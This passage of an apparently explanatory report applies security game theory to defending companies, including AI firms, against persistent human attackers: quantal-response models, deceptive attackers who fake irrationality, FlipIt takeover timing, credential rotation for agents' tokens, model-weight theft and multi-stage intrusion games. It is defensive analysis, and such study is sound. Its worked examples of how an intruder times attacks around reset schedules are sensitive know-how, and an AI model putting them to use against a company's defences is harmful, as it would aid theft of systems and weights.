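This version, called subjective-utility quantal response, keeps the rest of the formula the same and sets λ to 1. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from 33 people's choices in ten games. Raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points therefore deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. Players seem to have looked mainly for a poorly guarded gate.

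In a test on a further 100 sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions fitted the choices in 51%, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. A defence based on the new model beat MATCH significantly with 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost with one. It led the best improved version of MATCH by only five to three. The whole study covered 547 people and 11,102 games.

An APT's planners probably come closer to best-responding than people doing small jobs online, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. The experts' fitted λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, which is closer to best-responding but still some way off. Against the experts, the subjective-utility defence did better than ARMOR's algorithm on all 22 sets of payoffs, and significantly better on 19. Its lead over MATCH shrank to six significant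 wins against MATCH's three.

This is the best evidence here that professionals also make mistakes. But the experts were choosing a gate on a screen, while an APT can take months to choose a target and have a computer work out the expected payoffs.

### Choosing a mix against a fallible attacker

To use either model, the defender looks for the coverage probabilities that maximise the sum, over all targets, of

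(the predicted probability of an attack on the target) × (the defender's expected payoff from that attack).

More coverage at one target pushes attacks towards the others, so it can change every term in the sum. The sum may have several peaks, and a search that only climbs can stop at one that isn't the highest. Yang and colleagues therefore ran their search from many random starting points. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012) developed this computation further in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*. The Coast Guard's PROTECT system uses quantal response in practice.

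In the two-asset example, the two models give opposite advice. If the attacker follows quantal response with λ = 0.55, the company should guard the store about 74% of the time, up from two-thirds. If the attacker follows the subjective-utility version with the laboratory weights, the company should guard it about 63% of the time. The weights come from a different game, so this is only an illustration. The company's expected losses are:

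| Time the monitor spends at the store | Best-responding attacker | Quantal response | Subjective-utility version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds (equilibrium) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 74% | 2.22 | 1.95 | 2.20 |
| 63% | 2.22 | 2.07 | 1.95 |

The company saves 0.05 if it chooses the right model and can lose an extra 0.22 if it chooses the wrong one. The equilibrium mix loses exactly 2 in every case because of the minimax guarantee. A company in a zero-sum game therefore has little reason to model the attacker's mistakes unless it knows them well. The behavioural models did much better in the laboratory in general-sum games, where the equilibrium mix offers no such protection.

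### Snares in the forest

Airport police have almost no attacks to learn from, but rangers in a national park regularly find wire snares poachers have set for animals. In 2014 the same research group proposed PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which plans foot patrols using a model of how poachers choose where to go. The researchers had to rework it so that its routes followed ridgelines and other ground that people can walk. By 2016 rangers in Southeast Asia were using it regularly.

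The data come from rangers, who record the snares, carcasses and traces of poachers that they find on patrol. The records are therefore biased towards the places rangers visit, and even there rangers usually miss some snares. Suppose poachers set 20 snares in a valley that rangers often patrol and 40 on a ridge they seldom reach. If rangers find half of the snares in the valley and a twentieth of those on the ridge, they will record ten snares in the valley but only two on the ridge. Anyone who fitted a model to these records would conclude that poachers prefer the valley, and perhaps even that patrols attract them.

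Later models tried to correct for this by treating the chance of recording an attack as the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that rangers detect it. But ten recorded snares could mean that there were few snares and rangers searched carefully, or that there were many and they searched poorly. To tell which, the modeller needs some independent evidence of how well rangers search. It also helps if the rangers have varied their patrols enough to show how poachers respond.

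The main field tests evaluated forecasts of poaching. In Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area, rangers spent five months patrolling more than 450 square kilometres that a later model had sorted by predicted risk. They found more snares and snared animals in the areas with high predicted risk than in those with low predicted risk. This is good evidence that the model could predict where poachers were active, but it does not establish that patrols based on the model reduced poaching or that randomising them helped. The model also relied less on quantal response than earlier models had, and more on general machine-learning methods such as decision trees.

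### An attacker who feigns irrationality

A poacher who puts a snare in a bad place has probably made a mistake, but an APT might make a similarly bad choice on purpose if it knows that the defender is learning from its behaviour.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If the attacker strikes an unguarded target, the defender loses 1, and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. Both get 0 if the target is guarded. The defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, so it tries different probabilities of guarding each target and watches how the attacker responds.

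If the attacker were honest, the defender would guard A three-quarters of the time. The attacker would then strike A, and on average would gain 3/4 while the defender lost 1/4. If the attacker instead always behaves as if A were worth only 1, the defender learns to guard the targets equally often. The attacker still strikes A, but now gains 3/2 on average, and the defender loses 1/2.

In this example the attacker pretends that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to its maximin strategy, which the defender could have computed without learning anything about the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to Stackelberg games in general and shows that the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are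 optimal or nearly so.

The defender can counter this deception by deviating from the mix it has learned to be optimal. In the example, it could guard A half the time and B 49% of the time. An attacker who claims to value the two equally must then strike B to keep up the pretence, and gains only about 1/2, less than it would have gained honestly. Gan and colleagues showed how to compute the best such policy efficiently when the defender can list the possible types of attacker. In their simulations, it sometimes recovered nearly all of what the defender would have lost to the deception.

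The attacker can also fake its level of rationality. In 2020, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, considered a defender who fits λ to past attacks. Their example has these payoffs, with the defender's first:

| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard at target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against a best-responding attacker, the defender always guards target 1. The attacker strikes there anyway, and the defender gets 10. If the attacker instead strikes at random, the defender fits λ = 0 and moves the guard permanently to target 2 to avoid losing 100. The defender's average payoff falls to −9.5, while the attacker's rises from 1 to 4.5. The attacker can gain from this deception even without knowing exactly what value of λ the defender will learn.

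Nguyen and colleagues prove that pretending to be less rational never helps the attacker in a zero-sum game. But they, like Gan and colleagues, assume that the attacker keeps pretending forever. An APT preparing for one important theft has no reason to keep pretending. In the last example, it could pretend until the guard moved, then strike target 1 every time, for a payoff of 10 to itself and −20 to the defender.

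An attacker can gain by pretending to act randomly and then dropping the pretence, even in the zero-sum two-asset example. Suppose an intruder makes low-effort, random probes of the store and the gateway, and the company concludes that λ = 0. The company's best response to random attacks is to keep the monitor at the store all the time. The intruder then makes the real attack at the gateway, and the company loses 3, whereas the equilibrium mix would have kept its expected loss at 2.

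*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes earlier work in which a defender induces an attacker to respond truthfully, because the defender is more patient and the attacker discounts future rewards. But a company with quarterly targets may well be less patient than a foreign intelligence service.

### Too few attacks to fit

A company may not have enough data to be deceived in this way. In *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and Tambe point out that behavioural models need a lot of data to predict accurately, and question whether wildlife agencies have enough. When Nguyen, Yang and colleagues moved from eight targets to 24, they used 388 recorded choices to re-estimate just three weights. An AI company is unlikely to have hundreds of recorded attacks by one APT on the same set of assets.

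The attacks it does record will also be a biased sample, like the snares in the valley. The company sees only the intrusions its monitors caught, and skilled intruders try to avoid detection. Pooling records with other companies would add data but would also mix attackers with different aims and abilities.

According to *Beyond Best Response* (2026), models of deception in cyber-physical security, the protection of computers that control physical equipment, still assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Nobody had evaluated quantal response in this field, even though deception is meant to make attackers make mistakes.

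### Language models as players

Some attackers and defenders are now AI agents built on language models, and these make different mistakes from people. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) divides playing a mixed equilibrium into two steps, finding the right probabilities and then making choices that follow them. The experiments used matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick heads or tails and one of them wants the choices to match. In the asymmetric version, a player's equilibrium mix depends on the opponent's payoffs, which makes the right probabilities harder to find. Without a tool for generating random numbers, none of the models reliably followed the probabilities they were told to use.

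*Failure to Mix* (2025) had found the same gap a year earlier. Language models could work out the correct mixed strategy but failed to carry it out. People also have some trouble mixing. In laboratory games, their choices often come close to equilibrium on average, but individual players stray from it. Professional tennis players and penalty takers do better.

A model might also fail to realise that it should randomise. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to produce random choices. It uses a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race, and the game's equilibrium is to pick uniformly at random among the remaining horses.

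This weakness matters more for a defender than for an attacker. An attacker who knows the defender's probabilities doesn't need to randomise, because some single target is always a best response. An AI agent can also compare the expected payoffs of eight gates with a few lines of code, so the human players' mistakes are a poor guide to its behaviour. However, a defending agent that places the monitor by its own judgement may fall into a pattern that an attacker can learn. The company can avoid this by having the agent set the probabilities and a random-number generator make the draw.

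## FlipIt: a game of repeated, hidden takeover

In the security games described so far, the attacker strikes once and the game ends. An APT, however, may break into a server, lose access when someone reinstalls the software, and break in again a month later. For much of that time, the company doesn't know who controls the server. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game. Three of its four authors worked at RSA, a security company that had suffered an APT intrusion in 2011.

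### The rules

Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can seize it at any moment and then keeps it until the other player moves. Each move subtracts a fixed amount from the player's payoff. Moves are hidden, so a player can find out who holds the resource only by moving, and that move is wasted if the player already held it.

Each player's payoff, called the benefit, is

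(fraction of time in control) − (cost per move) × (moves per unit of time).

The defender's cost per move is *k*₀ and the attacker's is *k*₁. Both are measured in units of time, so a cost of 2 equals the value of two units of time in control. A defender's move might be resetting a password or reinstalling every critical server, and an attacker's might be a single deceptive email or a long campaign.

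The defender now chooses when to act instead of where. The attacker may know how often the defender moves, but the exact times have to stay secret, as the monitor's position did in the two-asset example.

### The equilibrium at fixed intervals

Suppose each player moves at fixed intervals, starting at a random point within the first interval. The random start is the only randomness in these strategies, and without it the opponent could predict every move.

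Let the defender make *r*₀ moves per unit of time and the attacker *r*₁, with the defender at least as fast. The attacker moves during any given gap between the defender's moves with probability *r*₁/*r*₀. The attack comes at a random point in the gap, so the attacker holds the resource for half the gap on average. The attacker therefore has control for a fraction *r*₁/(2*r*₀) of the time, and the benefits are

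defender: 1 − *r*₁/(2*r*₀) − *k*₀*r*₀

attacker: *r*₁ × [1/(2*r*₀) − *k*₁].

The bracket is the average profit from one attack, which is control for half the time between the defender's moves, minus the cost of the attack. The attacker gains by attacking more often if the bracket is positive, and does best never to attack if it is negative. A nonzero rate slower than the defender's is optimal for the attacker only if the bracket is zero, which gives *r*₀ = 1/(2*k*₁).

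The defender must also have no reason to change speed. Moving slightly faster reduces the attacker's share of the time by *r*₁/(2*r*₀²) per unit of extra speed and costs *k*₀. The gain and the cost balance when *r*₁ = 2*k*₀*r*₀², which equals *k*₀/(2*k*₁²). This equilibrium requires the attacker to be slower than the defender, so it exists only if a move costs the defender less than it costs the attacker (*k*₀ < *k*₁). The defender's net payoff is 1 − *k*₀/*k*₁ and the attacker's is zero.

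With *k*₀ = 1 and *k*₁ = 2, the defender moves every 4 units of time and the attacker every 8. The attacker has control a quarter of the time, but its move costs average 1/4 per unit of time, so it nets 0. The defender has control three-quarters of the time, also has average move costs of 1/4, and nets 1/2.

If the two costs are equal, both players net zero. If the attacker's cost is lower, the roles reverse, and the attacker nets 1 − *k*₁/*k*₀ while the defender nets zero.

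### Driving the attacker out

In this equilibrium, the attacker's net benefit is zero at every attack rate from none to one every 4 units of time, but the defender's benefit depends heavily on which rate the attacker picks. The defender gets 3/4 if the attacker never attacks and 1/4 if the attacker moves as often as the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues found the same weakness in general-sum security games.

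Here the defender can break the tie by moving slightly more often than every 4 units. Each attack then brings a net loss on average, so an attacker who knows the defender's rate should drop out. The defender keeps control all the time and nets almost 3/4, compared with 1/2 in the Nash equilibrium. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, if both sides move at fixed intervals and the attacker responds to the defender's rate, driving the attacker out is the defender's best choice whenever *k*₁ is more than about 0.54 times *k*₀. The defender can gain by announcing its rate if it keeps the timing secret.

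However, the defender has to know *k*₁. If it moves every 4 units because it believes *k*₁ is 2, but *k*₁ is actually 1, the attacker's best response is to attack about every 2.8 units. The defender then has control only 35% of the time and nets about 0.10.

An APT's *k*₁ may be low even if its attacks are expensive, because *k*₁ is the cost of an attack divided by the value of control. A government that badly wants access will keep attacking even if the defender acts often enough to make a criminal give up.

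### An attacker who learns the timing

An attacker often finds out when the defender last moved. For example, someone who has stolen a password can keep trying it and notice when it stops working. If the defender moves at fixed intervals, the attacker then knows the time of every future move and can move immediately after each one, keeping control almost all the time. In the example with *k*₀ = 1 and *k*₁ = 2, a defender who moves every 4 units now nets −1/4, since it bears the cost of its moves but is almost never in control.

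The defender can prevent this by drawing the gaps between its moves from an exponential distribution. The chance that it moves in the next minute is then the same however long ago it last moved. Knowing when the defender last moved therefore doesn't help the attacker, whose best strategy is to attack at fixed intervals or not at all.

In a third schedule, which van Dijk and colleagues call delayed exponential, the defender waits a fixed time after each move and then an exponentially distributed time. The defender no longer makes two moves in quick succession, but the attacker still can't predict when the next one will come. The table compares these schedules against an attacker who learns the time of the last move, with move costs *k*₀ = 1 and *k*₁ = 2. The last row comes from simulations, rescaled to these costs.

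| Defender's schedule | Average gap | Defender's time in control | Defender's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4 | about 0% | −0.25 |
| Exponential | 4 | 52% | 0.27 |
| Fixed | just under 2 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 2 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Delayed exponential | 3.6 | 100% | 0.72 |

A defender who moves every 2 units doesn't need to randomise, because an attack costs more than it can earn even if the attacker times it perfectly. Randomising matters more when moving that often is too expensive for the defender. If a move costs both players the same, a defender who moves at fixed intervals can at best break even against an attacker with perfect timing, while the exponential schedule nets about 0.13 and the delayed version about 0.16. Nobody has proved which random schedule is best.

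Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, moving at fixed intervals from a random start beats any schedule of independently drawn random gaps with the same rate. Random schedules include some long gaps, and an attack during one gives the attacker a long period of control. Whether a company should randomise its timing therefore depends on what the attacker can observe.

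### Passwords, keys and virtual machines

In 2012 the same group and three more colleagues applied the game to routine security work in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk et al.). They began with the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days. An attacker who knows the schedule can steal each new password as soon as the employee sets it.

They put the cost of resetting a corporate email password at $17, based on help-desk calls, and the value of controlling the account at $2 a day to either side. Stolen email passwords sold for $4 to $30. If a password costs the attacker $4, the best exponential schedule resets it every 289 days on average. The attacker steals it again every 35 days and has control about 94% of the time, and the company nets 6 cents a day. If a password costs $20, the company should reset it every 10 days on average. The attacker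 then gives up, and the company nets 30 cents a day.

Random timing therefore achieves very little when attacks take little effort. The company would gain more by making them harder, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login.

Bowers and colleagues also considered a firm that protects its documents with 10,000 cryptographic keys, each of which costs $1 to replace. Each stolen key costs the firm $200 a year but earns the attacker only $4 a year. An attack that captures all the keys costs the attacker $10,000, which takes three months to earn back. If the firm replaces every key slightly more often than every three months, at a cost of $4 per key per year, even an attacker who learns the schedule can't profit. If the attacker can't learn the timing, replacing the keys every six months is enough.

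These figures are for a thief who sells data. Suppose instead that each key is worth $400 a year to a foreign intelligence service. The attack then pays for itself in about 22 hours, and the firm would have to replace its keys more than once a day to deter it. That would cost over $400 per key per year to prevent a loss of $200, so the firm has to make the attack harder or find a cheaper way to replace keys.

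Defenders can make their moves with less effort by using virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on shared hardware. An operator can restore one from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, whereas cleaning a physical machine means wiping it and reinstalling everything. To make the attacker's moves take more effort, Bowers and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several servers so that a thief has to break into all of them.

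### Several resources at once

When a secret is split in this way, the defender has to decide whether to reset the servers together or at different times. Laszka, Horvath and colleagues extended FlipIt to several resources in *FlipThem* (2014) and found that the better choice depends on whether the attacker needs all of them or only one.

Suppose there are *N* servers and the attacker needs to control all of them at once. Both sides wait exponentially distributed times between moves. The defender resets each server once per unit of time on average, and the attacker strikes all the servers together at the same average rate. If the defender also resets them together, the attacker has control half the time. If the defender resets each server independently, the attacker has control only 1/(*N* + 1) of the time, which is a third with two servers and an eleventh with ten. Independent resets work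 better because resetting any one server ends the attacker's control of the full set.

If the attacker needs only one server, the advice is the opposite, and the defender does better to reset the servers together. Suppose the attacker strikes two servers independently. If the defender also resets them independently, the attacker controls at least one of them three-quarters of the time. Resetting them together reduces this to two-thirds, because each joint reset briefly gives the defender control of both.

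Laszka and colleagues also searched for a Nash equilibrium among more flexible strategies by having each side in turn choose its best response to the other. In the vast majority of cases the strategies kept cycling, which suggests that no equilibrium existed.

*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) describes such a cycle in a related game. Once the defender moves fast enough to drive the attacker out, the defender no longer has a reason to keep moving, but if it stops, the attacker comes back. A defender who commits to a schedule and keeps to it avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer a Stackelberg strategy to a Nash strategy here.

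### Credentials and servers in an AI deployment

FlipIt fits some of an AI company's assets quite well, such as the tokens that the purchasing agent from the first section carries for the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who steals a token controls part of the agent's authority until the company replaces it. If software issues the tokens automatically, each replacement takes very little effort, so the company can make them expire within hours. FlipIt's main lesson is that frequent, low-effort moves like these are valuable.

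If the attacker needs only one of the tokens, the *FlipThem* results favour replacing them all at the same time. The company should also check how the attacker got them. In the example, the attacker had compromised a minor tool that the agent uses. If the agent passes each new token to that tool, the attacker regains control without another attack, so replacing tokens doesn't help until someone cleans the tool.

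Rebuilding a server raises a similar problem, because a server restored from a clean copy still has the flaw that let the attacker in. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) reflects this by giving the defender two kinds of move. A "take" recovers the resource but leaves the attacker's knowledge intact. A "morph" also changes the system to make that knowledge out of date, for example by randomising a hidden detail that an attack relies on. Attacks take a random amount of time, and after the first success they tend to be faster until the defender morphs the system.

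Jones and colleagues found that morphing is not always worth its cost. When the aim is to deter the attacker completely, the best policy can switch abruptly from never morphing to morphing as often as possible. They conclude that practical advice would require fitting the model to real scenarios and data.

Even for credentials, FlipIt measures only part of the damage, because it treats harm as proportional to the time the attacker is in control. An attacker can approve a fraudulent payment within minutes of stealing a token, and replacing the token prevents further payments but doesn't recover the money. FlipIt works best for continuing harms, such as an intruder reading an agent's mail, and for companies that can absorb the losses between moves.

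Later versions of the game add features relevant to AI companies. For example, *BG-FlipIn* (2025) includes insiders, and *PoolFlip* (2025) trains strategies by reinforcement learning. But in most of these games, the players still compete for control of something the defender can take back.

### When one takeover ends the game

Van Dijk and colleagues restrict their model of APTs to attackers who want lasting control, "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Stealing model weights is a one-time mission, because the attacker still has the copy after the company has shut them out, rebuilt the server and replaced every password.

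The difference is large even if both sides play exactly as before. In the equilibrium with *k*₀ = 1 and *k*₁ = 2, the defender controls the resource three-quarters of the time. But if the resource is a set of weights that the attacker can copy immediately, the attacker gets them with its first move, which comes at a random point in the first 8 units of time. The company therefore loses the weights after 4 units on average, and the attacker's later moves only regain control of the server.

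FlipIt's measure of success also stops being useful. The benefit is an average over an endless game, so it would be the same whether the theft happened in the first week or the tenth year. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) mentions a version that discounts the future, which would reward the defender for delaying a theft. A company might instead try to minimise the probability of a theft before the weights become obsolete.

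The attacker's reasoning changes too. In FlipIt, an attack is worthwhile if the expected period of control before the defender's next move is worth more than *k*₁. A copy of the weights keeps its value after that move. If the copy is worth *W* to the attacker and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attempt is worthwhile when

*p* × *W* > *k*₁.

If *W* is 100 and *k*₁ is 2, the company can deter the attacker only by keeping *p* below 2%. Frequent moves help only if they reduce *p*, which they can't do in FlipIt because every attack succeeds immediately.

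In practice a theft takes time, so the defender can interrupt it. Suppose an intruder needs 5 units of time with uninterrupted access to get from a foothold to the weights, and each reset sends the intruder back to the beginning. If the company resets its systems every 4 units, the theft cannot succeed, even if the intruder knows the schedule. If the company instead uses an exponential schedule with the same average gap, the chance that a gap lasts long enough is exp(−5/4), or about 29% per attempt. After five attempts the intruder has an 82% chance of having stolen the weights.

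Random timing, which protected the company in FlipIt, is therefore dangerous here because a single long gap can give the intruder enough time to finish the theft. But fixed timing fails if the theft takes less time than the gap between resets. If the theft takes 3 units and the resets come every 4, an intruder who knows the schedule enters just after a reset and always succeeds. One who doesn't know it succeeds a quarter of the time. With the exponential schedule, both succeed 47% of the time. The company should first make its longest gap shorter than the fastest plausible theft. It can still vary the timing within that limit, but this gains it little.

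This calculation favours the defender because resets rarely send an intruder all the way back to the start. The intruder remembers the network's layout, as in the game by Jones and colleagues, and keeps any part of the weights already copied. Farhang and Grossklags come closest to modelling this. In their game, the attacker gains information gradually, the defender can't undo a leak, and each recovery removes only part of the attacker's foothold. The defender should move faster against a faster attacker until defending costs more than it saves, and then give up. But the game continues even after a complete compromise, and the defender can still regain something of value.

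Whether a leak is permanent depends on what leaked. Anwar, Atia and Guirguis (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for the Virtual Machines Migration Timing Problem*, consider an attacker who rents space on the same physical computer as a victim and gradually extracts its secrets. The cloud provider can move the victim to another computer, and periodically resetting credentials makes everything already stolen worthless. An AI company can likewise reset its agents' tokens, but it cannot make stolen weights stop working.

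Weights lose value as newer models appear, so their theft may not ruin the company. It can train a new model and defend it better.

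## Multi-stage intrusions: unknown payoffs and an intruder who sees the defence

FlipIt treats a takeover as a single event that gives the attacker the whole resource. A real APT has to work through several stages, so the defender has several chances to stop it. But the defender has to decide how much to spend at each stage without knowing whether an intruder is there.

Multi-stage games represent an intrusion as a series of smaller games. The outcome of each game, such as which computer the attacker now controls, is the starting point of the next. Researchers usually solve these games backwards, finding the equilibrium of the last stage from every possible starting position and then using the results as payoffs for the stage before.

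### From a phishing email to a chemical plant

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, model an attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that makes two liquids from four gases. The players are a defender and a user of the plant's network. The user is either an attacker or a legitimate employee, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender is either good or bad at detecting attacks, and the user doesn't know which. The game has three stages:

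| Stage | User's options | Defender's options |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Email ordinary employees, managers or fake staff profiles | Train employees, train managers or train nobody |
| Privilege escalation | Seek higher privileges or do nothing | Permit or restrict higher privileges |
| Sensor compromise | Send commands to the sensors with or without encryption | Monitor selectively or completely |

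The fake profiles are bait, and an attacker who emails one ends up on a quarantined computer. An attacker who gets into a manager's computer can reach higher privileges than one who starts from an ordinary employee's, and can then falsify more sensor readings for longer. The attacker aims to make the plant run inefficiently without setting off an alarm, because a shutdown would expose the attack.

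Legitimate users also send attachments, seek higher privileges and encrypt their commands, so these actions don't prove that a user is an attacker, but they can be evidence. Suppose the defender thinks that 10% of users are attackers, and that 80% of attackers and 20% of legitimate users seek higher privileges. By Bayes' rule, a user who seeks higher privileges is an attacker with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

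Huang and Zhu look for a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response at every stage given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Because the strategies and beliefs depend on each other, their algorithm starts with a guess at the beliefs, works backwards to find the strategies, works forwards to update the beliefs, and repeats until neither player could gain more than a small amount by deviating.

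The last stage shows why the players randomise. Complete monitoring costs *c* more than selective monitoring, but only complete monitoring catches malicious commands that are encrypted. Let *b* be the defender's belief that the user is an attacker, and let *D* be the benefit of catching an attack instead of missing it, before subtracting *c*. If an attacker attacks with probability *y*, complete monitoring is worth its cost when *b* × *y* × *D* is more than *c*. It follows from Huang and Zhu's payoffs that, if *b* × *D* is more than *c* and the attacker knows how good the defender is, the attacker attacks with probability

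*y* = *c* ÷ (*b* × *D*).

If *D* is ten times *c*, an attacker attacks half the time when the defender's suspicion is 20%, and a fifth of the time when it is 50%. Suspicion deters attacks because it makes complete monitoring worthwhile. Legitimate users lose nothing at this stage, since they encrypt their commands whatever the defender does.

Over the whole game, a defender who was good at detection earned up to 56% more than one who was bad at it. Preventing the attacker from gathering useful intelligence beforehand raised the defender's payoff by up to 41%. The attacker's ability to pass as an employee cost a good defender as much as $55,570, but this fell to $35,570 if the defender also kept its own type secret. (Huang and Zhu call this a 64% reduction, but 64% is the share of the loss that remains.)

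These figures depend on the payoffs. The plant simulation supplies the losses from falsified sensor readings, but it can't supply, for example, the attacker's cost when a phishing email fails. Huang and Zhu say the main challenge of their approach is identifying the payoffs and possible actions at each stage. They also assume that each player sees what the other did in the previous stage. As Collins and colleagues point out, this is reasonable when the defender can see everything a suspicious user does, but a stealthy attacker tries to prevent that.

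### Following an intruder's data

Huang and Zhu's attacker has only a few options at each stage, but an intruder on a real computer can take a huge number of routes. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2018) represents these routes as a graph. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its links are the information flows between them.

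The defence in this game is dynamic information flow tracking, which tags data from suspicious sources, such as network connections. The tag spreads to other data that mixes with the tagged data. At certain nodes, called traps, the system checks tagged data against security rules. Tagging everything would slow the computer down and raise many false alarms, so at each node the defender chooses the probabilities of tagging data, setting a trap and applying each rule.

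The attacker knows the graph but can't see the tags and traps. At each node, the attacker moves to a neighbouring node or gives up. Reaching the target of each stage earns a reward, and being caught brings a penalty and ends the game. The defender doesn't know which stage the attacker has reached.

The defender catches the attacker at a node only if the tag, the trap and the relevant rules are all in place, so the chance of detection is the product of their probabilities. If the defender tags a node half the time, sets a trap half the time and applies the one relevant rule 80% of the time, the chance of detection at that node is 20%. An attacker who passes through three such nodes escapes detection with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If the attacker knew these probabilities, a computer could quickly find the safest route, much as it finds the shortest route on a map.

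With a single stage, the equilibrium is also fairly easy to find. Moothedath and colleagues show that the defender should check only the minimum cut, which is the set of nodes that together block every route to the target and take the fewest resources to check. The defender gives each of these nodes the same chance of detection, and the attacker takes routes that cross the set only once. The attacker is then indifferent between these routes, as it is between the store and the gateway in the two-asset example.

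With several stages, the equilibrium is much harder to compute, for three reasons. The first is the number of situations that can arise. If there are *N* nodes, *M* stages and *L* possible entry points, the game has

2^(*N* + 2) × *N* × *M* × *L* + 1

states. Ten nodes, four stages and two entry points already give 327,681 states, and each extra node more than doubles the number. Second, the payoffs contain products of the defender's probabilities, so the linear programming that solves ordinary zero-sum games doesn't apply. Third, the game is general-sum, and nobody knows an algorithm that quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every general-sum game.

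Moothedath and colleagues therefore compute a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, an imagined mediator draws a plan for both players at random and privately tells each player its own part, and neither player can gain by disobeying. The algorithm treats each decision at each node as a separate player, and these players repeatedly shift towards the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, much more slowly than if it doubled with each added node.

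This makes the computation practical but weakens the result. The algorithm guarantees only that neither side can gain by changing one decision at one node, so an attacker might still gain by changing several at once. An APT and its victim also have no mediator, so the company would have to draw its part of the plan alone, and the attacker might then have a better reply than the one in the plan.

The experiment used data from an exercise by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which professional testers imitated a government-backed attack over three days. On the first day, the testers got in through a phishing email and a flaw in Firefox, then studied the machine, installed a backdoor and took data. Before simplification, the graph built from that day's logs had about 132,000 nodes and two million links. The entry points and targets were already marked in the logs, whereas a company under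 attack would have to guess them.

In *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2020) allow for errors in the checks and add innocent flows of data that look as suspicious as the attacker's. They prove that a minimum cut still gives a Nash equilibrium of this game. But the defender knows that exactly one flow is malicious, while a real company usually doesn't know whether it has an intruder.

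### What the defender would need to know

Collins and colleagues examined whether security staff could use models like these. They chose six search terms, such as "stealthy game", and ran each through Google Scholar twice, once for papers from 2017 to 2022 and once for highly cited papers of any age. They found 147 papers and kept 80 after removing duplicates and papers outside the review's scope. All 80 concern cybersecurity, so the review doesn't cover airport patrols.

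They found that the models always give at least partial guidance. Some models base their payoffs on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how severe a software flaw is and how easily an attacker can exploit it. FlipIt models an APT's stealth, games like Huang and Zhu's let the defender learn about the attacker, and other games link the stages of an attack. But no single model combines stealth, separate stages, links between computers and uncertainty about the attacker.

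Their main criticism is about how these papers use equilibria. In classical game theory, an equilibrium is usually a prediction of where players will end up as they adjust to one another, and the players don't have to compute it. But a company that wants to play its equilibrium strategy has to compute it beforehand, which requires knowing who the attackers are, what they can do and what they want. Collins and colleagues call stealthy attacks and a known list of the attacker's moves "fundamentally incompatible". Games with several types of attacker help, but those in the review typically allow only two possible sets of payoffs.

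One of the earliest models of intrusion detection shows how much can depend on the attacker's payoffs. The defender chooses whether to raise an alarm, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. The defender's payoffs come first:

| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| No alarm | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

Collins and colleagues object that no data support making a missed attack five times as bad as a false alarm. The attacker's payoffs matter more for the defender's strategy. If the defender raises an alarm with probability *a*, an attack earns the attacker 5(1 − *a*) − *a* on average. In equilibrium this equals zero, the payoff from waiting, so *a* is 5/6. If a successful attack were worth 1 to the attacker instead of 5, *a* would fall to 1/2. The defender's losses don't affect *a* as long as a missed attack is worse than a false alarm.

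The review judges the models by their assumptions, and Collins and colleagues did not test them against real attacks. A model with the wrong payoffs might still work better than a company's current defence, as ARMOR probably worked better than alternating checkpoints. But a company that adopts such a model should know how much a wrong payoff could weaken its defence.

### The price of a wrong payoff

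The two-asset example is zero-sum, so the company needs to know only its own losses, but it can get those wrong too. Suppose it has given the agents at the gateway access to its bank accounts since it last updated the model, so that an unguarded attack there now causes a loss of 9 instead of 3. The monitor still spends two-thirds of its time at the store, so the expected loss from an attack on the gateway is 9 × 2/3 = 6.

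With the right number, the company would set 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p*, so the monitor would guard the store 40% of the time and the expected loss would be 3.6. The outdated mix is no better than the best fixed choice, which is now to guard the gateway all the time and lose 6 at the store. It still beats the fixed choice the company would have made with the same outdated number, which would have been to guard the store all the time and lose 9.

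Overestimating the damage from an attack also causes losses. If an attack on the gateway really causes a loss of 1, the attacker strikes the store, and the defender loses 2 with the outdated mix but would lose only 1 by always guarding the store.

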